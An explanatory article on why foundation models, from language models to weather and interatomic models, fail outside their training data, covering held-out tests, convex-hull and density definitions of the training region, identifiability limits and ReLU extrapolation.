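# Why foundation models fail outside their training data, and what that means for science and safety-critical systems

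## The claim and the terms it uses

A foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train once on broad data and then adapt or prompt for many different tasks. The best-known ones produce text, while others forecast the weather, compute the forces between atoms or control robots. The National Academies' *Foundation Models and Traditional Modeling* (2025), which advises the US Department of Energy, lists materials science, fluid dynamics and energy systems among the fields that suit these models. Foundation models often score very well on data that their developers kept out of training, but they can be badly wrong on inputs unlike the training data or on new combinations of familiar inputs. How far a scientist or safety engineer can rely on a good score depends on how often these errors happen and whether anyone can notice them when they do.

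Six kinds of model come up repeatedly in the research:

| Kind | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Language | A sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) | Probabilities for the next token |
| Time series | Past values of some quantity | Its later values |
| Tabular | Table rows with known answers, plus a new row | The answer for the new row |
| Weather | The recent state of the atmosphere | Its state some hours later |
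| Interatomic | The kinds and positions of atoms | The energy and the force on each atom |
| Robot | Camera images, usually with an instruction in words | Movements |

TimesFM is a model for time series, TabPFN is a model for tabular data, and GRACE is a family of interatomic models. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, fits the definition of a foundation model only loosely because it does a single job, but it learns from data in the same way and people argue about it in the same terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the label "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. That label fits the language models but excludes most of the scientific ones.

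### A function fitted to examples

Every model in the table is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its weights. Training means collecting examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ, and adjusting the weights W until the function's outputs come close to the desired ones. Kramer (1992), in *Fault Detection & Diagnosis Using Neural Network Approaches*, gave a meeting on safety-critical systems the simplest recipe, which is to choose the W that minimises the sum of squared errors over the examples:

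Σᵢ [yᵢ − Net(xᵢ, W)]²

A language model is trained by the same kind of procedure, but with a different measure of error and with the next token of some existing text as the desired output. The procedure doesn't require a theory of the subject. Kramer, a chemical engineer, thought networks were useful precisely where engineers have no "functional theory of device behavior".

Working at Los Alamos in the late 1980s, Lapedes and Farber concluded in *How Neural Nets Work* that a trained network is a fixed formula, which describes a complicated surface passing near the training examples. Applying it to a new input is therefore either interpolation or extrapolation, as with any other fitted curve.

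### What a held-out test measures

A model with enough weights can reproduce its training examples and still be useless on anything else. Developers therefore set some examples aside before training and compute the model's error on them. This is called a held-out test. If the held-out examples come from the same probability distribution as the cases the model handles in use, the average error on the test is a fair estimate of the average error in use. Cases from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution.

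Sarle, who maintained an internet FAQ on neural networks, wrote that good generalization requires, among other things, that the training cases be a large and representative sample of the cases one wants to generalize to. A held-out test cannot check this condition, because the held-out cases come from the same collection as the training cases.

In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) trained a network on noisy points from the curve A cos Bx + Cx + D, with x between 20 and 40, and repeated the training 1,000 times from different random starting weights. Every run fitted the training data about equally well, so a score on held-out points between 20 and 40 would hardly have distinguished the networks. But when x ranged from 0 to 50, their error ran from about 29 to 185, with an average of about 67.

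An average can also hide failures that matter. *Before We Trust Them* (2026), a study of foundation models on navigation tasks, looks for invalid paths, broken constraints and unsafe choices that occur despite a high success rate.

### Inside and outside the training data

A model extrapolates when it predicts outside its training region, the part of the input space that the training data cover, by some stated measure. Researchers have defined the boundary of this region in several ways, which Kramer, Leonard and Ungar compared in *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, an MIT patent from the early 1990s. The crudest way takes the lowest and highest training value of each variable as limits. The resulting box is too large because it can include areas far from any training data, such as the corner with high temperature and low pressure for a chemical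 plant where the two rise together.

The convex hull excludes that corner. It is the smallest convex set that contains all the data points, or equivalently the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins. But Kramer and colleagues noted that a hull can contain regions with no data, so they used local density instead. Their system reports extrapolation when too few training points lie near the input.

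No standard definition of extrapolation emerged. The patent states that nobody had yet defined a measure of extrapolation for neural networks. Almost thirty years later, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defined interpolation and extrapolation using the convex hull and reported that, surprisingly, a search had found no existing definition in the machine-learning literature.

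An input can be outside the hull without being out-of-distribution, and the reverse is also possible. After 99 random measurements of a single quantity, the next one has a 2 in 100 chance of setting a new record, high or low. A record measurement would be outside the hull but still in-distribution. If a medical model was trained on patients aged 20 to 40 and 60 to 80, a 50-year-old patient is out-of-distribution but well inside the hull. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the field has no universally robust account of when an input should count as out-of-distribution.

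A case can also be new only because it combines familiar parts in a new way. Compositional generalization is success on such cases, where each part occurred in training but the combination did not. Doubts about whether neural networks can do this date back to at least 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* that human thought is systematic: anyone able to think one thought can also think others related to it in content. They took this as strong evidence that the mind is not, at the cognitive level, a neural network of the kind popular at the time.

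### Two meanings of "black box"

Calling a model a black box can mean two things, and Karpatne, Jia and Kumar (2024) make both complaints in *Knowledge-guided Machine Learning*. One is that the model has no scientific theory built into it, so nothing prevents an output that violates, say, the conservation of energy. The other is that nobody can read an explanation of the outputs from the weights.

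A model can be a black box in one sense but not the other. A physics-informed neural network is trained with a penalty for violating known equations, but its weights are as hard to interpret as any other network's. Kepler's laws, conversely, are short, legible formulas that fitted Tycho Brahe's observations before Newton supplied the theory behind them. Large scientific models are often black boxes in both senses. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) give GraphCast as an example in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* It contains no explicit representation of fluid dynamics, yet systems of its type often beat traditional numerical solvers. They argue that the lack of explicit physics makes such models harder to verify and their limits harder to map.

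Good predictions do not establish what a model has learned. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two hypothetical models that predict a phenomenon equally well, one using the phenomenon's real structure and the other using a structure of its own. Explanations extracted from the two models are also equally faithful, because a faithful explanation describes the model's structure, whether or not that structure matches the phenomenon's.

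### The argument

The case against relying on test scores runs as follows.

1. Test scores measure performance inside the training region.
2. Scientific and safety-critical uses often ask about cases outside it.
3. Outside it the data do not fix the answer, and models often get it wrong.
4. The errors often come without warning.

So a high test score does not establish that a model is reliable in such uses.

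The claim is that a model's score alone is no reason to expect it to work outside its training region, although it might work well there. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), on language models that generate scientific data, makes a much bolder claim. It predicts catastrophic failure for parameter combinations outside the convex hull of the training examples, and holds that fine-tuning (further training on new data) only enlarges the hull. Clear successes outside the hull would refute that claim but not the four-premise argument, because "often" allows for exceptions.

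An ordinary held-out test measures performance inside the training region almost by construction. The exception is a test deliberately built from cases outside that region. Kutz and colleagues propose such a test for models of physical systems, with the answers held only by a referee. Without such a test, there is what the *International AI Safety Report* calls an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

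Scientists often want predictions for cases outside the training data. Kutz and colleagues give the example of gravitation, whose laws people learned from celestial mechanics and then used to plan a moon landing. Karpatne and colleagues describe lake water quality, where a few lakes have plentiful measurements and the great majority have little or no monitoring. In safety work, fault data are scarce because plants seldom fail. As early as 1992, Kramer warned that this scarcity often limits networks that learn to recognise faults from examples.

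The premise about wrong answers has a logical part and an empirical part. Choy (1993), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, raised the logical part by asking a Usenet group how anyone can be sure of a network's output beyond the range −π to π if it learned y = cos x only within that range. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, ran nearly the same experiment with a sine curve. A certain ninth-degree polynomial stays within about 1% of the sine between −π and π but diverges from it past π, so with a little noise the training data could have come from either. A plain network had an error of 0.3% inside the range and 155.9% between π and 3π. TabPFN's error outside the range was 226.2%. TimesFM, however, continued the wave with an error of only 8.9%, which is why the premise includes the word "often".

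Errors this large also occur outside toy curves. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (2026) tests a GRACE model on SMAX, a collection of atomic structures outside its training data. The test scores each atom by how far its surroundings depart from the training data, and divides the atoms at a boundary score. The average force error was 0.123 electronvolts per ångström for atoms below the boundary and 8.4 for those above it, almost seventy times as much. The most extreme structures contributed a long tail of errors.

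Some old evidence also points the other way. Lapedes and Farber called extrapolation "a far more dangerous procedure than interpolation" and observed that when the inputs are strings of bits, every new input requires extrapolation. By that reasoning, networks should have failed dismally at tasks with symbols, but they did not, and Lapedes and Farber listed the reason as an unsolved problem.

Kramer and colleagues pointed out that a neural network does not indicate when it is extrapolating and that its outputs carry no error bars. Karpatne and colleagues describe black-box models as highly overconfident on out-of-distribution data. With language models, fluent prose makes unsupported statements harder to detect, as *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) observes. Engineers can change the usual design so that a network does give a warning. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*,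 Pomerleau had a road-following network of the early 1990s also reproduce the camera image it had just received. When a one-lane road widened into a two-lane street, both the steering and the reproduction went wrong. The two errors had a correlation of 0.92, so the vehicle could use the reproduction error as a signal to slow down.

### Who disputes what

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about a hundred input dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data, so hull membership cannot be what separates success from failure. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes their account of how networks operate but agrees that the hull is not the relevant criterion. This objection applies directly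 to *The Novelty Horizon H_N*. It does not refute the four premises if some other measure, such as density or distance, marks the training region.

Others expect broader data to close the gap. They cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which Shalyt and colleagues summarise as saying that methods built on massive computation and data often outperform those built on human theory. On this view, important cases lie outside the training region of today's datasets, but enough additional data would bring them inside it, so that models could interpolate rather than extrapolate. The GRACE experiments offer some support. The model that had not trained on SMAX placed 28.9% of its atoms beyond the boundary, while a model of the same architecture with SMAX in its training data placed only 3.0% there.

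A third group holds that models need built-in structure, meaning known laws or symmetries that constrain what they can learn. Kutz and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Max Welling's reply to Sutton: "The trouble starts when we need to extrapolate." Karpatne and colleagues doubt that scientific data can ever be broad enough, because natural systems vary so much over space and time. *Learning Biomolecular Motion* (2025) blames the failures of learned molecular force fields on networks being "interpolators, not extrapolators". It recommends physical constraints and a return to physics-based formulas wherever uncertainty is high. This group mostly accepts all four premises for black-box models but denies that they hold for every model that learns from data. In the sine experiment, for example, Aguilar and colleagues gave TabPFN the sine and cosine of x instead of x, and its error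 outside the training data fell from 226.2% to 0.1% without any change to its weights. However, choosing those inputs required knowing beforehand that the curve was periodic.

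## The convex hull and what it can tell us

The convex hull is the most precise boundary that researchers have proposed for the training region, and a computer can check it without knowing anything about the model. A point z is in the hull of the training points x₁, …, xₙ if there are weights λ₁, …, λₙ such that

z = λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1

For the training points (0,0), (10,0) and (0,10), the hull is a triangle. The point (4,4) is inside it because the weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 produce it. To produce (6,6), the points (10,0) and (0,10) would each need a weight of 0.6, which leaves −0.2 for (0,0). So (6,6) is outside the hull, even though both of its coordinates are within the training data's range of 0 to 10.

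Finding the weights is a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) note in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* that a computer can do this in polynomial time, although finding the faces of the hull is much harder. The program they print omits the condition that the weights be non-negative, so (6,6) would pass. Without that condition, the program tests whether a point lies in the affine hull, the smallest flat space (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) containing the data.

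In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord calls a prediction interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull, extrapolation if it falls outside the convex hull but within the affine hull, and hyperpolation if it falls outside both. If a laboratory ran all its training experiments at one pressure, predicting the result at any other pressure would be hyperpolation.

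The hull can serve as a "validity domain", the region where a user is willing to rely on a fitted model. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces this use for neural networks back to a 1994 paper by Courrieu.

### Why almost every new point is outside in high dimensions

A point is outside the hull exactly when it lies farther in some direction than every training point, meaning that some weighted sum of its coordinates is larger than the same sum for any of them. For example, the coordinates of (6,6) add up to 12, while those of the training points add up to at most 10. A space with hundreds of dimensions has so many directions that nearly every new point lies farther than all the training points in at least one of them.

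Even if real images vary in only a few ways, keeping new images inside the convex hull of the training data can require a very large number of training points. That number depends on the dimension of the data's affine hull, the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, which can be large even for a one-dimensional curve. Balestriero and colleagues tested this by simulating data along a curve that bends through all the dimensions of the surrounding space. The number of training points needed grew exponentially with the dimension of that space. When they instead confined the data to a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding further dimensions around it did not change the number needed.

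They also tested real images, using the internal features of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network that turns each image into 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images:

| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
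| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The ImageNet training set had a million images, and 30 features were still enough to put almost every test image outside.

However, these images are not far outside the hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) measured each test image's distance from the hull by finding the closest mixture of training images. Every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image was outside, but even the farthest CIFAR-10 image was only about a quarter of the hull's diameter away. Random points would be much farther out. Yousefzadeh therefore distinguishes a moderate step outside the hull from leaving the scope of the training data, such as using a shoe classifier to find tumours in liver scans.

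### A theorem that understates the case

Balestriero and colleagues also cite a theorem, which they credit to Bárány and Füredi (1988), about N training points spread uniformly through a d-dimensional ball. As they state it, the probability that a new point is inside the hull tends to 0 as d grows if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and tends to 1 if N is above it.

The second half is wrong. *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (Sidorov, 2018) gives a short proof, using Bárány and Füredi's approach, that the hull of N points in a ball fills at most N/2^d of the ball's volume. A new point therefore has at most that probability of being inside the hull. In 100 dimensions the supposed threshold is about 10^13 points, and with that many the probability is still below 10^−17.

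The figure 2^(d/2) applies to a different question, whether any of the N points lies inside the hull of the others. Each point does so with probability at most (N − 1)/2^d, so the probability that at least one does is below N²/2^d. This bound stays small until N gets close to 2^(d/2).

Getting one new point inside the hull takes far more data. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) gives thresholds of roughly d^(d/2) points for a ball and 2.14^d for a cube. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) gives about e^(d/2) for data from a normal distribution. With d = 100, these formulas give 10^100, 10^33 and 5 × 10^21 points. The results hold in the limit of large d, so the figures for 100 dimensions are only indicative, but no dataset comes close to them. Correcting the theorem therefore strengthens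 the conclusion that Balestriero and colleagues drew from it.

Scientific data often have far fewer dimensions than images, and their variables tend to vary together. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang, 2026) examined eight scientific and engineering datasets, keeping only the directions that account for 99% of the variation in the training inputs. Between 46.0% and 99.6% of the test points were inside the hull. The highest figure came from the Naval dataset, whose 14 variables vary almost entirely in two directions. Including the last 1% of the variation, by using all 14 variables, reduced the share of the same test points inside the hull from 99.6% to 1.3%.

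### Being outside the hull and being wrong

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, warns that failure is "almost guaranteed" when an input is unlike the training set or outside it. It is referring to a "conceptual distance" from the training data. If "outside" meant outside the convex hull, the warning would apply to practically every photograph given to an image classifier, yet good classifiers get most of them right.

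For smaller datasets, though, Balestriero and colleagues may go slightly too far in denying that the hull has any predictive value. Barbiero and colleagues ran three standard classifiers on 109 public datasets and calculated separate F1 scores for test points inside and outside the hull. F1 accounts for both false positives and false negatives, and its maximum is 1.

| Classifier | Inside the hull | Outside the hull |
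|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Points outside were harder on average for all three classifiers, but a drop of 0.04 to 0.09 is a long way from guaranteed failure.

In reply to Balestriero and colleagues, Bonnasse-Gahot looked for a space in which the test points lie inside the convex hull of the training data. He trained networks to classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and recorded the activity of the 128 units in the last hidden layer. He then compressed this activity into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers with an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. When he fed the reconstructed activity back into the classifier, 4 to 8 numbers were enough to preserve its accuracy. In the compressed spaces of up to 8 dimensions, almost all the test images were inside the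 hull of the training images.

However, compression can make points appear to be inside the hull when they are outside it. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight popular dimensionality reduction methods to the corners of a hypercube. Each corner is outside the hull of the others, but the resulting two-dimensional pictures did not show this. Bonnasse-Gahot's result is partly protected from this problem because his compressed numbers retain the information the classifier uses. But sorting images into ten classes requires little information, so a model with richer outputs might need many more numbers, and its test points might then be outside the hull again.

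His second result, which does not depend on that question, is that distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the classifier was right better than hull membership did. He compared the two using 16 numbers per image, which put about half the test images inside the hull and half outside. An image outside the hull but close to a training image usually got the correct label, while an image inside but far from any training image was more likely to get a wrong one. The effect of membership was inconsistent across networks and datasets. The effect of distance was consistent except for some measures applied to the simplest networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly anyway.

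Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks both sides are probably right. He argues that most predictions are outside the hull of the raw data but close to interpolation along the latent manifold, the curved lower-dimensional surface that natural data are thought to occupy. He expects networks to do badly once they leave that surface. This is plausible but hard to use as a test, because nobody can directly check where the surface of a complicated dataset ends.

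### A ring and a straight line

Suppose all the training points lie on a circle of radius 10 around (0,0). The centre is halfway between (10,0) and (−10,0), so it is inside the hull, but the nearest training point is 10 units away and the data contain no evidence about the function's value there. If a function f(x, y) fits the data, so does f(x, y) + c(100 − x² − y²) for any number c, because the added term is zero everywhere on the circle. At the centre the added term is 100c, which can be any number.

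The hull test is also wrong about new points on the circle itself. No mixture of other points on a circle lies on that circle, so every new point falls outside the hull, however densely the training points are packed around it. The same happens on a hollow sphere in any number of dimensions. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) describes a 1963 result by Wendel, which implies that in d dimensions, 2d random points on such a sphere (200 points in 100 dimensions) have an even chance of enclosing its centre.

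Conversely, a model can be accurate on inputs outside the hull. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) compares two versions of a decision-tree model trained on data from the linear law y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃, with a little noise. Both were trained on inputs between 0 and 1 and performed about equally well on new inputs in that range. On inputs between 1.3 and 2.0, all of them outside the hull, the version with an added Gaussian process (a statistical method that also estimates uncertainty) was much more accurate. An ordinary linear regression would also have done well, since the law keeps the same form outside the training range. The hull is the same for all these models, so it cannot explain why some fail and others don't.

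Whether a number is inside the hull can depend on how it is written. Freeborn recounts an experiment in which Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, trained a network on the function f(x) = x using only even numbers. The network worked for other even numbers nearby but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones. On the number line, 7 is inside the hull because it is between 6 and 8. In binary, every even number ends in 0 and 7 ends in 1, so 7 is outside both the convex hull and the affine hull.

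### Other ways to mark the training region

Several other measures avoid some of these problems.

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) uses a definition in which extrapolation occurs when test inputs fall outside the support of the training distribution, and notes that this is not fully compatible with the hull definition. The support definition gives the right answers for the ring. But we can't determine the support from a finite sample, and the support of a normal distribution is the whole space, so no input would count as outside it, however extreme.

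Density estimation avoids this by measuring how common similar inputs are in the training data. *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025) divides test points into interpolation and extrapolation with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on each training point and adds up the bumps. This method needs a lot of data when there are many variables. If a range contains 30% of the values of each of ten independent variables, only about six in a million training points are in range on all ten.

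Distance to the nearest training point is simpler to compute, but it depends on the units and the representation. Yousefzadeh notes that moving a cat to another part of a photograph, or changing the background, can produce an image that is far from the original in pixel space. A graded measure can also use the features a network has learned. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) objects that the hull only separates inside from outside, although a prediction just outside it may still deserve trust. The paper proposes a continuous cost in feature space that softly approximates the hull.

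Lastly, one can keep the hull but compute it over a few variables that an expert considers important. For the ring, the angle and the distance from the centre would be a good choice. Every training point has a distance of 10, so the centre is now outside the hull and new points on the circle are inside. This suits an engineer who knows which variables drive the process, but the test does not cover any variable left out.

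| Measure | Empty centre of the ring | New point on the ring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Inside | Outside | Excludes nearly everything in high dimensions |
| Support | Outside | Inside | Unknown in practice |
| Density | Outside | Inside | Needs very large samples |
| Distance to nearest point | Outside | Inside | Depends on the representation |
| Hull over chosen variables | Outside, if chosen well | Inside, if chosen well | Ignores the other variables |

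None of these measures accounts for the straight line, because they all use only the data. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) also includes the model, by measuring how much models of a given class that agree perfectly on the training support can disagree at a given distance from it. If the class contains only linear functions, models that agree on the training range of the earlier example agree everywhere, so the uncertainty is zero at any distance. If the class is flexible enough to include the extra term c(100 − x² − y²), the models can disagree without limit at the centre of the ring. The definition is hard to apply to a real language model, because nobody can survey all the models that would have fitted its training data equally well. But it shows that the data alone do not determine how far beyond them a model can safely predict.

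### Which reading of the claim survives

Models can succeed outside the convex hull of their training data and fail inside it. A hull over a few variables is still modestly useful as a warning. When Yadav and colleagues held out the highest tenth of one variable at a time, uncertainty estimates from single models became less reliable on all eight datasets.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that errors tend to grow as an input moves away from the training data in the features that matter for the task, unless the model's built-in assumptions happen to match the true law. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits was fairly accurate on seven of the ten printed digits but poor on 6, 7 and 9. The study describes each image by how the network's output responds to small changes in the network's weights.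 Accuracy was higher where this description resembled that of the training images.

The GRACE models provide similar evidence from chemistry, with a large gap in force error between the two sides of the boundary. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* also reports a rank correlation of 0.638 between the grade and individual atoms' errors on the unfamiliar SMAX structures, but only 0.285 on held-out structures from the training collection. So the grade is much better at identifying large errors among unfamiliar structures than at ranking the small errors among familiar ones.

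Models can, however, still work well far from their training data. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and they are trained on noisy images that lie in thin shells around the original training images. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that a model trained on ImageNet leaves these shells early when it generates an image and spends most of the process outside them. Such models still produce convincing new images.

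The weaker reading also risks being circular. There are so many possible features and distances that a researcher could always choose a combination, after seeing the results, that places the failures outside the training region and the successes inside. The claim can be tested only if the researcher fixes the measure and the boundary before seeing the model's errors on the new cases.

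## Why the data do not fix the answer outside, and what networks predict there

Wherever someone draws the boundary of the training region, the measurements inside it are compatible with more than one law outside it. Aguilar and colleagues make this precise for data that come from a limited range of inputs, which they call the window. Two processes P₁ and P₂ are observationally equivalent on the window if the typical difference between them there is no more than some small number ε:

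√(average of [P₁(x) − P₂(x)]² over the training distribution) ≤ ε

The definition doesn't limit how much the processes differ outside the window.

Suppose that one of the two processes produced the data, and that an analyst has n measurements from the window, each with a random, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The analyst knows both formulas and only has to decide which one is responsible. The analyst may use any test, but it will usually do better when one process is the true one than when the other is. Proposition 1 of the paper limits its chance of being right in the worse of these two cases:

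chance of a correct decision ≤ Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5, the same as a coin toss. The limit rises with more measurements or a larger gap between the processes, and falls with more noise.

The sine experiment described earlier compares sin x with its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!. The typical gap between them is 0.0016 between −π and π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. With 128 measurements and a noise level of 0.1, the formula limits the chance of correctly identifying which function produced the data to 54%. Raising that limit to 95% would take about 42,000 measurements.

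This result applies to neural networks and to every other method that uses only data from the window, including held-out tests, cross-validation (repeatedly fitting a model to part of the data and scoring it on the rest) and judging a graph by eye. A physicist who picks the sine must be relying on knowledge that did not come from those data.

The result also differs from the better-known "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. He showed that all learning algorithms do equally well on unseen inputs when their performance is averaged over every possible labelling of the inputs. The usual reply, that real data are far more regular than a random labelling, doesn't help here because the sine and the polynomial are both smooth and easy to write down. Aguilar and colleagues explain that regularity is a local property, while extrapolation depends on a function's global behaviour.

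With little or no noise, however, the limit approaches 100% and rules out nothing. The published sine experiment used 128 noiseless points, so the data contained enough information to tell the two formulas apart. SINDy, a method that looks for a formula with few terms, recovered the polynomial perfectly from the polynomial's own values. When given values of the sine instead, it again built a polynomial, with an error above 9,999% outside the window. The failures in this experiment therefore come from each method's bias toward certain functions. Noise would add a second problem that no method could overcome.

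### Choosing the inputs

A feature map is a transformation that someone applies to the inputs before the model receives them. The pair (sin x, cos x), which replaced x in the sine experiment, is a point on a circle of radius 1. As x goes from −π to π, the point travels once around the circle. As x goes from π to 3π, it travels around the same circle again, so every test input lands on or right next to a training input. All three models benefited, as their errors between π and 3π show:

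| Model | Given x | Given sin x and cos x |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

The percentages are the average error divided by the average size of the true values, so a model that always predicted zero would score 100%. The researchers trained a separate plain network for each kind of input, while TimesFM, like TabPFN, kept the same weights. Inside the window, both plain networks had an error of 0.3%, so a held-out test there would have given no reason to prefer either.

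This example is easy for feature maps because one of the two new inputs is the target itself. A harder example uses the target sin x · cos 2x and the inputs sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. No weighted sum of those inputs equals the target, and linear regression had an error of about 82% outside the window. A network learned a nonlinear combination of the inputs and had an error of 2.5%.

Feature maps can also help with images. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to recognise tumours in stained tissue from three hospitals and measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a random tumour image a higher score than a random normal one. The AUC was 0.998 on new images from the same hospitals but only 0.754 on images from another hospital, which stained its tissue differently. When they converted every image to a common stain, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light, the AUC at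 the other hospital rose to 0.984. But standardising each colour channel within each image gave 0.987, so the physical model wasn't essential. The improvement came from removing a difference between hospitals that had nothing to do with tumours.

### Why the right features can still fail

The functions x² and 4^(x−1) are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and differ by at most about 0.26 in between. At x = 10, x² is 100 and 4^(x−1) is 262,144. Taking logarithms of both input and output turns y = x² into a straight line, log y = 2 log x. Linear regression on the logarithms of noisy points between 1 and 2 had an error of 3.2% on the range from 2 to 10.

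TabPFN received the same logarithms and had an error of 85.4%, slightly worse than its 80.3% on the raw numbers. The logarithm of x runs from 0 to 0.69 in the training data and from 0.69 to 2.30 in the test data. Unlike the circle, this feature map leaves the test inputs outside the training range, so the model still has to extend the line. TabPFN's predictions stayed close to the training outputs. A model that always predicted 4, the true value at the upper edge of the training range, would have an error of about 90%.

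*From Tables to Time* (2025) traces this behaviour to how TabPFN's developers pretrained its second version. They generated artificial tables and randomly split each table's rows into rows with known answers and rows to predict. With a random split, the answers to predict usually lie within the range of the known answers, so the model is rarely trained to predict values outside that range.

Newer versions of TabPFN can extrapolate further. *TabularMath* (2026) tested TabPFN v2.5 on tables derived from school arithmetic problems, including cases with answers beyond the training range. On those cases, the model's median R² was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than predicting the average. But it gave the correct answer only 7.8% of the time, so it had picked up the trend without being able to do the calculation.

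A suitable feature map must therefore be paired with a model that extrapolates correctly from the new inputs. Aguilar and colleagues found the same in a simulated chemical reaction whose rate depends on the product of two concentrations. Linear regression given this product as an input had an error of 0.0% outside the training concentrations. A neural network with the same inputs had an error of 16.9%, not much better than the 24.4% of a network given only the concentrations.

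The model also needs enough data. In a test with four interacting periodic inputs, a network that received the exact sines and cosines did worse than predicting the average when trained on 81 points, but reached an R² of 0.988 with 625. The researchers estimate that the required number of points grows roughly as 4 to the power of the number of inputs, which is about 65,000 for eight inputs.

### What measurements just past the edge add

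Data from a region where the candidate laws disagree can separate them. To test this, Aguilar and colleagues drew 200 noisy points from a sine curve between −π and 0 and used linear regression to fit four candidates: one using sin x and cos x, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and one using x alone. With cross-validation on the 200 points, they selected the sine and cosine version in 81.3% of 300 trials and one of the polynomials in the rest. When they instead scored the candidates on 100 more points between 0 and π, closer in than the final test region of π to 3π, they selected the sine and cosine version every time.

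The extra strip of data can be much narrower than that, but not arbitrarily narrow. A strip 0.6% as wide as the training window led to the right choice only 57% to 69% of the time, which is worse than cross-validation. With 100 points, a 5% strip led to the right choice 90% of the time and a 20% strip 99% of the time. Success depended on the quantity from Proposition 1, √n times the gap divided by the noise, except that n and the gap now refer to the strip.

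A scientist who cannot collect new data could imitate this method by holding back the most extreme measurements for testing instead of a random sample. The method works only if the right candidate is on the list, and testing on the strip can eliminate only candidates that already fail there. Some other function could match the sine up to π and differ from it beyond that point, and Proposition 1 would then apply to the wider window.

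### Straight lines

If several continuations are consistent with the data, the network's design and training determine which one it produces. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With a single input, such a network computes a chain of straight pieces joined at bends. Training moves the bends to fit the data. There are no data to fit beyond the edge of the training range, so the last piece continues in a straight line.

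Suppose a ReLU network fits y = x² very accurately for x between 0 and 2. The slope of x² at x = 2 is 4. If the network continues with that slope, it predicts 4 + 4 × 8 = 36 at x = 10, while the true value is 100.

More data between 0 and 2 would not fix this. If the last straight piece joins the curve at 1.5 and 2, its slope is 3.5 and the prediction at x = 10 is 32, even though the piece is never off by more than about 0.06 inside the training range. Extra data can make the last piece shorter and bring its slope closer to 4, but that only moves the prediction closer to 36. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes the same effect for ReLU networks fitted to x² between −3 and 3. More training points help the network place the pieces better inside the interval, but the outermost pieces still extend indefinitely.

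Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the predictions of networks with many inputs approach a straight line along every ray from the origin, with a slope that can differ from ray to ray. Any ReLU network must eventually become straight along each ray because it has a finite number of pieces. The new part of their result is the rate. At a distance t from the origin, the slope differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks like 1/t.

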